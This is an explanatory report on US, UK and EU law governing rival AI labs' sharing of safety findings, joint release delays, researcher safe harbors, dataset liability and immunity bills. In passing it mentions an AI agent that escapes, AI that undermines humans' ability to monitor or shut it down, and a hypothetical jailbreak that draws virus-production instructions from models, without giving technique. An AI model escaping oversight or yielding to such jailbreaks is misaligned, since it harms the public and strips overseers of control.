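All six members of the Frontier Model Forum (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) have joined its information-sharing agreement. It covers vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities specific to the most advanced models, including any that could help someone build a biological or nuclear weapon. The agreement gives members a channel and rules for sharing, but it cannot exempt them from antitrust law. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is not a member, and neither is any startup. A small developer may therefore never hear about a flaw that also affects its own model.

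Companies can ask the government about a plan in advance. The Justice Department answers with a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge the plan, and the FTC can issue an advisory opinion. According to Just Security, these answers often take months, which is far too long for a lab that has just discovered an attack. The delay would matter less if an exchange asked once for approval of its standing rules, because members could then send individual reports without asking again.

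The National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees that courts will judge joint research ventures between rivals under the rule of reason. If the companies notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing their agreement, a successful plaintiff can recover only its actual loss instead of triple that amount. This might suit a long-term project to build shared safety tests, but it is a poor fit for two researchers who need to talk the same day and have no written agreement.

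General guidelines issued in 2000 also gave companies some reassurance until the two agencies withdrew them in late 2024. Under those guidelines, a research venture was presumed lawful if at least three independent rivals could do comparable research, according to ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026). A venture that included all six Forum members might not have met that test. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) reported that the agencies were working on a replacement in July 2026.

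Cybersecurity offers the closest precedent. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC found that lawyers had been warning companies against sharing threat information with competitors. The agencies issued a policy statement that antitrust law should not be "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing." The statement covers technical details, such as a malicious program's signature, not prices or business plans. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes it as a useful model for sharing AI vulnerabilities, but notes that it does not settle whether rivals can coordinate the timing of a release. Like other agency policies, the statement cannot block suits by customers or state attorneys general, although a court may find the agencies' view persuasive.

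Congress went further in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Its antitrust clause lets private companies exchange threat indicators, defensive measures or related help for cybersecurity purposes without violating antitrust law. Unlike the policy statement, the clause also protects them in private lawsuits. But Congress wrote it to address attacks on computer systems. If someone tricks a chatbot into explaining how to grow a dangerous virus, nobody has broken into a computer, so a warning about the trick may fall outside the act. The clause also expires with the rest of the act unless Congress renews it.

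The agencies had issued no equivalent statement for AI by August, according to Just Security. Woodward said in September that the administration was considering updating its cybersecurity guidance. In mid-November, antitrust experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) were still calling for guidance.

### The July bill, clause by clause

On July 23, 2026, two Democrats and two Republicans introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* in the Senate and the House. Its antitrust exemption applies only to efforts to reduce one of six risks:

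1. China, Russia, Iran or North Korea steals, distills, develops or uses AI in a way that significantly threatens national security.
2. AI substantially helps someone develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon.
3. AI disrupts critical infrastructure, or takes it out of its operators' control, with serious effects on security or public health.
4. AI substantially reduces the ability of those responsible for it to monitor, contain or shut it down.
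5. AI improves its own capabilities, or those of other AI, in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of the first four.
6. AI is open to unauthorized access that creates a substantial risk of any of the first five, or that benefits one of the four named countries.

The list leaves out many common harms. A lab that warned rivals about a flaw that led chatbots to encourage self-harm or help with ordinary fraud would usually have to rely on existing law.

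The bill's exchange clause lets two or more companies give each other information or assistance about a covered risk. Assistance includes software, hardware, data and staff, so one lab could lend another its engineers. The clause does not permit companies to fix prices, divide up a market, monopolize, boycott or exchange price and cost information. The equivalent list in the 2015 act also rules out exchanging customer lists and plans for future competition. The bill omits both prohibitions, which gives labs more room to discuss their release plans.

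Under the bill, companies may also agree to delay or limit the development, testing, release or use of AI. They must first send the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division a written notice that identifies the risk and the proposed restriction. They do not have to get the department's approval or wait for a reply. The bill sets no maximum length for a delay. The ban on boycotts and market division applies by its terms only to the exchange clause, so the main limit on delays is the companies' purpose.

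The exclusive purpose of the companies' action must be to reduce a covered risk. The bill defines this to mean that no more than "an insubstantial part" of the action serves another purpose. A small commercial side benefit might therefore be acceptable, but the bill does not explain how a court should measure it.

A company that receives information is protected only if it uses the information for security and has reasonable internal controls against other uses. For example, it might keep a rival's report within its safety team. If it passes the report to its sales staff, it loses its protection, but the sender does not automatically lose protection.

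The exemption is an affirmative defense, so the companies must prove, by the ordinary civil standard, that they acted in good faith and solely for the purpose the exemption allows. Unlike agency guidance, the defense would protect them against private lawsuits and most state antitrust claims.

The attorney general can ask a court for an injunction to stop conduct that breaks antitrust law. The exemption protects the companies only if they can prove their good faith and purpose. Even then, the court may stop them if the attorney general shows that their actions are reasonably likely to increase AI security risks overall.

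The bill does not affect tort claims. In the earlier example of the escaped agent, the lab could tell the exchange how the agent got out without breaking antitrust law, because the escape falls under the fourth risk. The logistics company could still bring both of its claims and use the leaked report as evidence. The bill also does not change privacy law, confidentiality agreements, export controls or foreign competition law. It exempts notices of a delay from public-records requests, but not ordinary safety reports.

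### Sharing a jailbreak

A jailbreak is a prompt or technique that gets a model to ignore its safety rules. Suppose a lab finds one that gets its own model and four rivals' models to give instructions for producing a dangerous virus. The lab sends the other labs the technique, some test results and a filter that blocks most attempts.

The antitrust risk is low even under current law. The message contains no prices or plans, and it helps each lab improve its product, so a plaintiff would struggle to show any harm to competition. The bill would also give the lab a specific defense, because the jailbreak could help someone develop a biological weapon. It would mainly save time, since the lab's lawyers could approve such messages in advance instead of examining each one.

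The message could become riskier if the lab added that it would postpone its next model until everyone had installed the filter, and invited the others to postpone theirs. The bill would protect an agreement to postpone models only if the labs had first notified the Justice Department.

Under the bill, victims of a later attack could still sue a lab for negligence if it had ignored the warning. Protecting the lab from such suits would reduce its incentive to fix the flaw.

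### Agreeing to postpone a release

In the second case, three labs are each about to release a model that is unusually good at biology. A June 2026 executive order asks them to give the government 30 days to examine new models before release, but all three think 90 days would be safer. None wants to wait 90 days alone, because it would launch 60 days after the others. Each lab might accept a delay that applied to all three, which is why Just Security uses a similar situation to argue for the exemption.

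Under current law, a court might treat an agreement among the three labs to wait as illegal per se. Customers who proved that the agreement cost them $50 million could collect $150 million. The labs could instead decide separately, but any lab that waited would risk losing business to the others. They could also jointly ask Congress to require a 90-day review, since antitrust law generally allows competitors to lobby together.

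Under the bill, the labs would send their notice and could begin the delay the same day. If a customer sued, the labs would have to prove that safety was their exclusive purpose. An email from one lab's finance chief welcoming another two months of selling the old model at full price could put that in doubt. The attorney general might also seek an injunction if the new models were needed to find and repair security flaws, since delaying them could leave the public less safe.

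The notice would also record that the labs knew about a specific danger before they released their models. The bill limits how the government can use its copy of the notice, but does not clearly prevent an injured person from demanding the labs' internal documents about the same danger.

### Cartels and excluded rivals

The bill drew more attention after September 12, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. He asked for a waiver that would let competing labs discuss joint limits on the pace of development, according to *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026). AI companies then approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026).

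Antitrust officials from both parties were skeptical of AI companies' request for an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," meaning that established companies would use the rules to keep competitors out. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, said that genuine cooperation on safety needs no exemption because antitrust law does not prohibit it. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request "a ruse." PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that some smaller technology companies also fear a waiver would strengthen the largest ones.

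A safety agreement could exclude small companies without mentioning them. Suppose the largest labs agree that every advanced model should be tested for 90 days before release, and big customers start to require it. A startup that spends $10 million a month and has $25 million in the bank would run out of money before it could release its model. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also rent computing power to other AI developers. If they agreed to withhold it from a startup that refused to wait, they might argue that they were limiting a dangerous deployment, and the bill's ban on boycotts does not clearly cover the delay clause.

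The sponsors answer that the companies bear the burden of proof, must notify the Justice Department before any coordinated action and remain liable for anything done in bad faith. Their summary lists price fixing, market division and boycotts as still illegal but omits that the bill states this only for exchanges. Just Security adds that the exemption would help small developers, which have fewer lawyers and no seat in the Forum. The bill would make it legally safer for large labs to share findings with a startup but would not require them to. A startup left out of a joint delay might not know about it, because the notice is secret.

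Most of the experts consulted by the Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption for coordinated slowdowns and preferred guidance. One pointed to a long history of industries using safety to justify standards that limited competition. Another warned that the engineers' case may prevent courts and agencies from weighing safety benefits against harm to competition. If so, guidance would be enough for sharing a jailbreak but not for a joint delay, because an agency cannot change a Supreme Court ruling. The case for new legislation is therefore strongest for joint delays, which are also where a cartel could do the most harm. State attorneys general have resisted fixed safe harbors for information exchanges between competitors, according to *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities for Competitor Collaborations*.

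### The June amendment and the bill's prospects

Representative Bob Latta, one of the bill's sponsors, had proposed a similar exemption in June as an amendment to the House's annual defense bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) contains nearly the same six risks, but it gives the government more power:

| | June amendment | July bill |
|---|---|---|
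| What it allows on delays | Exchanging information or assistance to coordinate a delay | Coordinating or agreeing on the delay itself |
| Who must receive notice | The attorney general and the FTC | The head of the Justice Department's antitrust division |
| Who can seek an injunction | The attorney general or the FTC | The attorney general |
| What can defeat the exemption, besides failing to prove it | Either agency decides that the companies are acting in bad faith or are unreasonably anticompetitive | For injunctions only, the attorney general shows that overall risk is likely to rise |
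| Infrastructure risks | Include threats to "national economic security" | Omit that phrase |

Under the amendment, companies could lose their protection if an agency later disapproved of their conduct, and private plaintiffs could then use that decision against them. A lawyer could rely more safely on the July bill, which leaves the decision to a court. However, the July bill would weaken oversight, particularly since the FTC would no longer receive notices or be able to seek an injunction under the exemption's terms.

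Neither version had become law by early December 2026. Latta introduced the separate bill on July 23, a day after the House passed its defense bill. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that the House had not adopted his amendment. The separate bill went to the House Judiciary Committee, and the bill-tracking site FastDemocracy (2026) listed no further action by late August.

Reports in September left it unclear whether the exemption was in the defense bill. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had secured a narrow version earlier in the year, before further negotiations. Asianet Newsable, relaying Bloomberg, reported that the legislation had been folded into a defense bill. If the final defense bill omits the exemption and the separate bills do not pass before the new Congress begins in January, the sponsors will have to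 start again. Democrats will control both chambers of the new Congress, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

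## What protects firms that share evaluations, datasets and safety tools?

An antitrust exemption would let rival labs exchange tests, data and filters, but other people could still sue over what the labs share. The other protection a contributor needs depends on what it contributes. An outside evaluator mainly needs the model owner's permission to test. A firm that releases a dataset may infringe the rights of people whose information or work is in it, and a firm that gives away a safety tool may be sued if the tool fails.

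### Evaluations: permission to test

Suppose a researcher with an ordinary chatbot account uses a jailbreak, without asking the company first, to test whether the chatbot will help write malware. The company could take action against her under computer-access law, copyright law or its contract with her.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act applies to people who exceed their permitted access as well as to intruders. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people exceed their access when they enter parts of a system that are off-limits to them, not when they use permitted access for a forbidden purpose. The researcher had the right to log in, so breaking the chatbot's terms of use probably does not violate the act. She would face more legal risk if her jailbreak exposed other customers' conversations.

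In 2022 the Justice Department announced that it would no longer charge good-faith security researchers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, according to CyberScoop. Companies can still bring civil suits. The policy concerns flaws in computer security, so it may not cover a test of whether a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice.

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing a technical lock that controls access to a copyrighted work, such as a program. It is unclear whether a jailbreak does that. The Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions every three years, but in October 2024 refused one for research on AI trustworthiness. The Copyright Office had concluded that many of the researchers' difficulties came from platforms' control over accounts, which an exemption would not change.

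The company's simplest response is to close the researcher's account, which it can do without a court's approval. She cannot finish her study without access. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) complained that leading companies' terms of service prohibited safety research. Yet in July 2023 top AI companies had promised the White House that they would encourage outsiders to find and report flaws. A study of seven leading developers found that none offered outside researchers comprehensive protection, according to Stanford University's HAI institute.

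In March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for a safe harbor for independent evaluation. Klyman and his co-authors asked Congress to create one, because several companies had indicated they would not change their policies until the government required it. They acknowledged that academics publish plenty of work on AI safety even without a safe harbor, but said much of it came from labs with direct connections to the companies they assessed. The threat of a ban may therefore affect who does the testing more than how much testing gets done.

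They also wrote that safety testing adds no safety risk, which is too strong. A researcher who gets a model to explain how to make a virus more dangerous now has the explanation and could leak it. A safe harbor needs rules for handling such results.

### HackerOne's standard promise

HackerOne runs programs through which companies invite outsiders to find flaws in their systems. In January 2026 it published the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard promise that its customers can adopt. According to HackerOne, an adopting company agrees to:

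- treat good-faith AI research as authorized and take no legal action over it;
- exempt researchers from some restrictive terms of service; and
- support researchers if someone else brings a claim over authorized research.

The first promise matters most under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, because a researcher with permission is not accessing a system without authorization. HackerOne says in its guide that a company cannot withdraw the protection from research already done and should not decide alone whether a researcher acted in good faith. If the two sides disagree, they should look to common standards for security research, though those standards are open to interpretation.

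The promise covers only AI systems that the adopting company owns or controls, according to Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing*. A bank might adopt it for a customer-service chatbot that runs on another company's model. The bank could not then sue a researcher for testing the chatbot in good faith, but the model's developer, which made no such promise, could still ban her. A prosecutor could still charge her, and a customer could sue her if the test exposed his account details. The bank would have to support her against the customer, but would not necessarily have to pay the damages.

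HackerOne argues that the promise also helps the company that makes it, because some privacy laws treat authorized and unauthorized access differently. A company that authorized a test may have a better argument that the test was not a data breach it must report. Companies have to opt in to the AI version, whereas HackerOne turns on its older safe harbor for ordinary security research by default in new programs.

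### Audits and reduced penalties

A company may also sue over an evaluator's conclusions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors use confidential information to check AI companies' safety claims. It warns that a company could sue an auditor if its share price fell after the auditor published an honest finding. Auditors usually have much less money than the developers they examine, so the risk of a lawsuit might lead them to refuse to audit the most dangerous systems.

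The paper recommends a safe harbor that would protect good-faith researchers and auditors from lawsuits and the loss of their accounts. To qualify, they would have to test under disclosed rules, report findings responsibly and avoid taking or misusing sensitive information. In a dispute, they would have to show they had met these conditions. Developers could offer much of this protection by contract before any legislature acts.

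Brundage and colleagues warn against creating a liability gap. Suppose an auditor approves a lab's safeguards after skipping half the tests, and the safeguards then fail. If the law protects the auditor for doing the audit and the lab for having had one, an injured person can sue neither. The warning deserves attention because several contributors to the paper work for organizations that evaluate AI models, which would benefit from broad protection.

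The paper's glossary describes a different kind of safe harbor, modeled on other industries. A company that finds a violation through systematic auditing, promptly discloses it and corrects it can receive a reduced penalty or immunity, except in certain serious or bad-faith cases. The Environmental Protection Agency's self-reporting policy works similarly. The paper's formal recommendation covers researchers and auditors but does not address penalties for developers.

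Such a discount has to be large if regulators rarely find violations themselves. Let F be the fine, p the chance that the regulator would discover the violation anyway, and r the share of the fine that the regulator waives. Staying silent costs an average of pF, while disclosing costs (1 − r)F. Disclosure is cheaper only if

**r > 1 − p**

With a $1 million fine and a 20% chance of discovery, a lab that stays silent expects to pay $200,000. A 50% discount for disclosure still leaves a $500,000 fine, so the lab keeps quiet, but a 90% discount cuts the fine to $100,000, so it comes forward. If the chance of discovery is 5%, the discount has to exceed 95%. A regulator that inspects more often can offer a smaller discount. This calculation leaves out private lawsuits, which a regulator's discount does not prevent and which disclosure may provoke.

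Brundage and colleagues are cautious about protecting developers from those lawsuits in return for an audit. They think the case for protection is strongest when a user knowingly misuses a model in a way that even the best practices could not plausibly prevent. They say a broad shield in exchange for a shallow audit by unqualified auditors would leave almost everyone worse off.

### Datasets: privacy and copyright

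In August 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches by some 650,000 users so that researchers could study them. It had replaced the users' names with numbers. Within days, *The New York Times* identified one user, a 62-year-old widow in Georgia, from her searches. AOL withdrew the data and apologized, and users sued. Chatbot conversations would be harder to anonymize because people often describe their health, work and families at length.

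California's privacy law exempts data that a firm has stripped of identifying details. The firm must publicly commit not to re-identify anyone and must require recipients by contract to follow the same rules. A lab can sign such contracts with a dozen members of a private exchange, but this is much harder with anonymous users who download a file from a public website. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation still applies if someone could reasonably link the data to a person. It relaxes some rules for scientific research but does not exempt it, and the maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher.

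Copyright law may allow a firm to build a dataset but not to distribute it. LAION, a German nonprofit, assembled a free dataset for training AI by collecting links to online pictures and their captions. It downloaded each picture to check that the caption matched. In 2024 a Hamburg court ruled that copying one photographer's picture for this purpose was lawful under a German exception for scientific text and data mining, which is based on an EU directive. LAION published only the links and captions, but the Stanford Cars dataset contained the photographs themselves, so EVOX could argue that anyone hosting it was distributing copies.

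A lab can reduce its copyright risk by sharing links to copyrighted material, or instructions for collecting it, rather than copies. But links stop working, so two labs that use the same safety test a year apart may test their models on different data.

### When possession is a crime

Sharing links did not keep illegal material out of LAION's data. Stanford researchers found more than 3,000 entries that were likely child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a dataset that developers used to train many leading image generators. *Cornyn, Kim Introduce Bill to Combat AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Office of Senator John Cornyn, 2025) cites this finding. Developers who downloaded the linked pictures may have stored some of that material on their own computers.

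American federal law makes it a crime to knowingly possess child sexual abuse material. A developer that never checks its data can say it did not know the material was there, but it loses that argument if it checks and finds an illegal image. The law provides a defense for someone who has fewer than three images and promptly destroys them or reports them to the police, but a large dataset may contain hundreds. Online service providers must report the material when they become aware of it, and they have some protection from lawsuits for reporting. They do not have to search for it, and a university group that builds a dataset may not count as a provider.

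Senators John Cornyn and Andy Kim introduced the PROACTIV AI Data Act in July 2025 to make screening less risky. NIST would publish voluntary practices for detecting, removing and reporting known abuse images in training data. Firms that followed them would receive limited liability protection if their automated tools accidentally collected such images. According to LegiTrack, a site that summarizes bills, the protection would cover developers and data collectors but not companies that only deploy AI. It would not cover intentional misconduct or gross negligence, and firms would have to report what they found to law enforcement and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children.

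Screening software usually recognizes known images by comparing their digital fingerprints with a list, so employees do not have to view the whole dataset. This method misses new images. A sensible safe harbor would still protect a firm that missed one after careful screening, because otherwise following the practices would give the firm little legal certainty.

Some organizations have screened their data without the bill. LAION withdrew its dataset in December 2023 and released a cleaned version in August 2024, after checking its links against lists from child-protection groups. Cornyn's office cites nearly half a million AI-related reports to the national center in the first half of 2025, compared with fewer than 70,000 in all of 2024. Bloomberg later reported that Amazon had filed most of the 2025 reports after scanning data it had gathered for training. A large company can therefore screen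 data without special protection, though a small developer may be more cautious. The center said it could do little with Amazon's reports because the company had not identified where the images came from, so a law that rewards reporting also needs to specify what a useful report contains.

The Senate sent the bill to its Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced. LegiList's *PROACTIV Artificial Intelligence Data Act of 2025* (2025) showed no later action as of June 2026. The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

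PROACTIV would not help a tester checking whether a model can generate child sexual abuse images, because the tester may create one deliberately. In Britain, a generated image that looks like a photograph can be illegal even if it shows no real child, as Mondaq's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* explains. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) says that companies therefore could not test safeguards against such images, or faced significant legal risk if they did.

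Britain's Crime and Policing Act, which became law on April 29, 2026, lets a minister authorize organizations to test for child abuse images, extreme pornography and intimate images made or shared without consent. The minister must first make regulations, which both houses of Parliament have to approve. Authorized organizations would then have a defense if prosecutors charged them over the testing. The regulations can set conditions and fees, let the minister suspend an authorization, and make breaking the conditions a crime punishable by a fine.

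The act does not itself authorize any tester. Only some of its provisions took effect on June 29, according to DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). The act also creates an offense of making or possessing a tool designed to generate child abuse images, which was not yet in force in August. People accused of it can defend themselves by proving that they acted to prevent, detect or investigate crime. A tester relying on that defense might not know until trial whether they are protected, whereas an authorized tester knows before the work begins.

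Testers also need to know how to report what they find. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that only one gave guidance on child sexual abuse material. A tester who attaches an illegal image to a report may commit another crime by sending it, and the recipient then has a copy. Labs can often learn enough without the image if the report gives the model's version, the safeguard that failed and how often it failed.

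### Free tools: the limits of a license

Firms usually give away software under a standard open-source license. The MIT license, one of the most common, offers the software "as is" and disclaims all liability. The Apache license is similar but makes an exception where the law does not allow such a broad disclaimer. Under the Apache license, a company that offers its own customers a warranty also does so at its own risk and must protect the original contributors from any resulting claims.

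These terms give a lab strong protection against businesses that use its tool. A business that downloads a free filter generally cannot sue for breach of warranty when the filter fails. A court may still refuse to enforce the terms if the lab was grossly negligent or caused harm deliberately, and consumer law restricts them in many countries.

A license binds only those who accept it, so a disclaimer in a license or sales contract generally does not prevent an injured stranger from suing. For example, a pedestrian hit by a delivery robot never agreed to the license for the free program the robot uses to detect obstacles. In *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), a New York court allowed a driver to sue a carmaker for negligence after a defective wheel collapsed, although he had bought the car from a dealer. Other American courts adopted the same approach.

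The stranger's claim may still fail for other reasons. Courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses, so the bank customer in the earlier example, who lost $80,000 to a scam that a donated filter missed, might have no claim against the lab. Strict product liability usually applies only to businesses that supply products commercially, and American courts disagree about when software counts as a product.

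The Biden administration's 2023 cybersecurity strategy proposed a law to stop powerful software makers from disclaiming all liability by contract, as NTIA noted. It also opposed holding open-source developers responsible when companies build their components into commercial products. Congress did not enact the proposal.

### Section 230 and filtering tools

Section 230, a 1996 US federal statute best known for protecting websites from lawsuits over what their users post, also gives suppliers of filtering tools a specific immunity. Section 230(c)(2)(B) protects providers of an "interactive computer service" when they supply the technical means to restrict access to objectionable material. These providers can include companies that supply software to filter or screen content.

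Zango, a company that offered free videos and games to people who viewed advertisements, sued Kaspersky for interfering with its business after Kaspersky's security software blocked its program. In *Zango v. Kaspersky* (2009), the Ninth Circuit ruled that this immunity protected Kaspersky. The court noted that this part of Section 230 does not expressly require good faith, unlike the neighboring part that protects websites when they remove content. Judge Raymond Fisher agreed with the result but warned that a company could abuse the immunity to block its competitors.

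Enigma and Malwarebytes both sold software that removes malicious programs. In 2016 Malwarebytes began to flag Enigma's products as potentially unwanted, and Enigma alleged that it did so to win customers. In *Enigma v. Malwarebytes* (2019), the Ninth Circuit held 2–1 that Section 230 immunity does not cover blocking a competitor's program for anticompetitive reasons. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2020, though Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that lower courts had interpreted Section 230 too broadly.

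Neither Zango's case nor Enigma's settles whether the statute protects the supplier of a filter that blocks too little, because both companies complained that a filter had blocked too much. If a filter missed a chatbot's dangerous answer and someone was harmed, the supplier could argue that the statute covers "any action taken" to make a filter available, even a poor one. The injured person could reply that Congress wanted to encourage companies to restrict harmful material, not to excuse them for failing to do so.

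A safety filter would also have to fit the statute's other terms. The statute protects the blocking of obscene, excessively violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable" content. The court in *Enigma* thought the last phrase could cover unwanted content that Congress had not foreseen in the 1990s, so instructions for making a biological weapon would probably qualify. It is less clear whether the immunity covers a filter that runs entirely on the user's computer. Kaspersky met the definition of an interactive computer service partly because its customers connected to its servers for updates.

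Before releasing a tool, developers may struggle to find out whether this immunity covers it. Ethan Zuckerman, a professor, asked a federal court to declare that the immunity would protect his planned tool for unfollowing everyone on Facebook. A judge dismissed the case in November 2024 because Zuckerman had not built the tool yet.

### The EU's open-source exclusion

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which will cover software marketed after December 9, 2026, makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of negligence. It excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, so a volunteer who publishes an open-source safety filter would not be liable under the directive, but could still be liable for negligence under national law.

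A lab that charges nothing may still not qualify. The directive's explanatory text treats a supply as commercial if the supplier receives a price, or receives personal data that it uses for anything beyond improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. Nonprofits generally qualify unless they act commercially. It is less clear whether a large AI company qualifies when it gives away a filter but sells the models that the filter protects, because a court might see the free filter as part of that business.

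Some AI developers publish models under licenses that forbid dangerous uses. Such a license might discourage misuse but make it harder to claim the exclusion, because the explanatory text describes open-source software as free for anyone to use, modify and redistribute.

If a company builds a free component into a product it sells, an injured person can claim against that company for a defect in the component. The directive does not apply to the original developer if it supplied the component noncommercially. The company cannot use a contract to limit what it owes the injured person. These rules give the company a reason to test the component before using it, and spare the developer a claim that could be far larger than anything the developer earned.

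Only individuals can claim compensation under the directive. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, and certain damage to property and data. If an AI agent damaged a business's server, the business would have to rely on other law.

### A biology filter that misses a question

Suppose a lab releases a free classifier, a small AI model that checks users' questions and blocks those about making dangerous toxins or viruses. The lab publishes test results showing that the classifier catches 97% of dangerous requests, but only 70% of those spread over several messages. A company that sells a chatbot to biology students adds the classifier and drops its own checks on conversations to save money. A user spreads his request over several messages, gets the instructions and poisons four people, who sue the company for $6 million.

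In the United States, the company would struggle to make the lab pay, because the license disclaims liability and the lab had disclosed the weakness that the user exploited. The four victims did not accept the license, so they could sue the lab for negligence as well.

American courts often apply a rule to people who volunteer to protect others. A careless volunteer can be liable for physical harm if the carelessness increased the danger, if the volunteer took over a duty that someone else owed the victim, or if the harm resulted from someone relying on the volunteer. The victims could argue that the company relied on the classifier when it dropped its own checks. The lab would answer that it had published the 70% figure, so relying on the classifier alone was unreasonable.

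The lab would also blame the poisoner. A deliberate crime can relieve an earlier careless party of liability, but courts are less willing to accept this argument when the precaution was meant to prevent that crime, and the lab built the classifier to stop people like this user.

Section 230(c)(2)(B) offers the lab its best chance of an early dismissal. If the court reads the immunity to cover missed questions, the victims can recover only from the company or the poisoner. If it does not, a jury might assign the lab 20% of the blame, in which case it would owe $1.2 million. In some states, the victims could collect the full $6 million from the lab if the company could not pay. The immunity for suppliers of filters would not obviously help the company, because the victims are suing over an answer that its own chatbot generated.

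The result could be different in Germany if the new directive covered the chatbot. The victims would have to prove that the chatbot was less safe than people are entitled to expect and that this defect caused their injuries. They would not have to prove negligence, and the poisoner's crime would not reduce the company's liability. The lab would fall outside the directive if it had released the classifier noncommercially. But if it had required companies to send it their users' conversations, and had used those conversations to train a model it sells, the exclusion would probably not apply and the victims could claim against the lab too.

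## When is a shield justified, and what should be required in return?

The lab that published its classifier's 70% figure improved its defense, but the poisoning victims could still sue it. Some proposals would let AI developers earn full protection from such claims by disclosing information or letting the government test their models. Others would make developers more liable.

### Three offers of immunity

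In June 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025*, or RISE Act. It concerns AI products that licensed professionals, such as doctors and lawyers, use when serving clients. If such a product made an error that harmed a client, the developer would be immune from civil suits as long as it had met certain conditions.

The developer would have to publish a model card and a model specification before deployment and keep both up to date. The model card describes the product's training data, performance, intended uses and limitations. The model specification contains the instructions that shape the product's behavior, including any hidden prompt and the guidance for people who rate its answers during training. The developer could remove only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and would have to justify each removal in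 writing. The developer would also have to tell professionals about the product's known failures.

The immunity would not cover recklessness or willful misconduct, and clients could still sue for fraud. The developer would have 30 days to update its documents after releasing a new version or discovering a serious new failure. For example, a developer might learn on March 1 that its medical tool miscalculates doses for children, and publish nothing. If the error harmed a child on March 20, the developer would keep its immunity unless a court considered its conduct reckless. If the harm happened on April 10, the developer would lose its immunity if the missing update caused the harm.

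In *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), Senator Lummis's office argues that developers face legal risk even when trained professionals use their tools responsibly, and that differing state rules discourage investment. Under the bill, professionals would remain responsible for checking the tool's output. But a doctor who checks carefully and still misses an error has not been negligent, so the patient's family might have nobody to sue. AIP's page tracking the bill, *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* (2025), lists no cosponsors and no action after introduction.

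OpenAI had made a vaguer proposal three months earlier, in a letter to the White House science office. Lehane (2025), the company's policy chief, suggested that AI companies could volunteer to work with the Department of Commerce, which would help test their models and give them classified information about threats. The government would strongly protect any information the companies shared and give them "liability protections including preemption from state-based regulations" on the security of advanced models. (Preemption means that federal law overrides state law.) Lehane said in an interview that avoiding state rules should be part of the incentive to participate, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

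The proposal combined protection for sharing with a separate reward for taking part. It did not specify whether the reward would stop lawsuits by injured people or only enforcement by states, and it did not make protection depend on the results of the government's tests. If the reward did cover injury claims, a company could submit a model for testing, release it despite poor results, and still be immune from those claims.

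Senator Bill Cunningham introduced Illinois SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, in February 2026. It covered developers that had trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations or more than $100 million worth of computing. They would not be liable for a "critical harm" unless they caused it intentionally or recklessly.

A critical harm meant that the model caused or materially enabled at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm also had to come from either the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or the model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

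In return, the developer had to publish a safety protocol and follow it before releasing the model. The protocol would summarize how the developer tested for critical harms, what results would cause it to act, and how it protected and monitored the model. At release, the developer also had to publish a summary of its test results. The bill set no minimum standard for the tests or safeguards, and it let developers remove trade secrets from both documents. It also excused developers from the requirements if they did not reasonably foresee that the new model would differ materially from one they had already evaluated.

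A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by agreeing to follow the EU's code of practice or by letting a federal agency test its models. The act would stop applying if the federal government adopted overlapping requirements.

Strangely, the threshold would have let victims sue a merely careless developer for negligence if its model enabled a chemical attack that killed or seriously injured 99 people, but not if the attack killed or seriously injured 100.

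### The dispute in Illinois

OpenAI testified for SB 3444. In *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*, Tolomia (2026) reports that a company spokesperson said the bill would reduce serious risks while letting the people and businesses of Illinois use the technology. Another representative, Caitlin Niedermeyer, warned against inconsistent state requirements and called for a federal framework.

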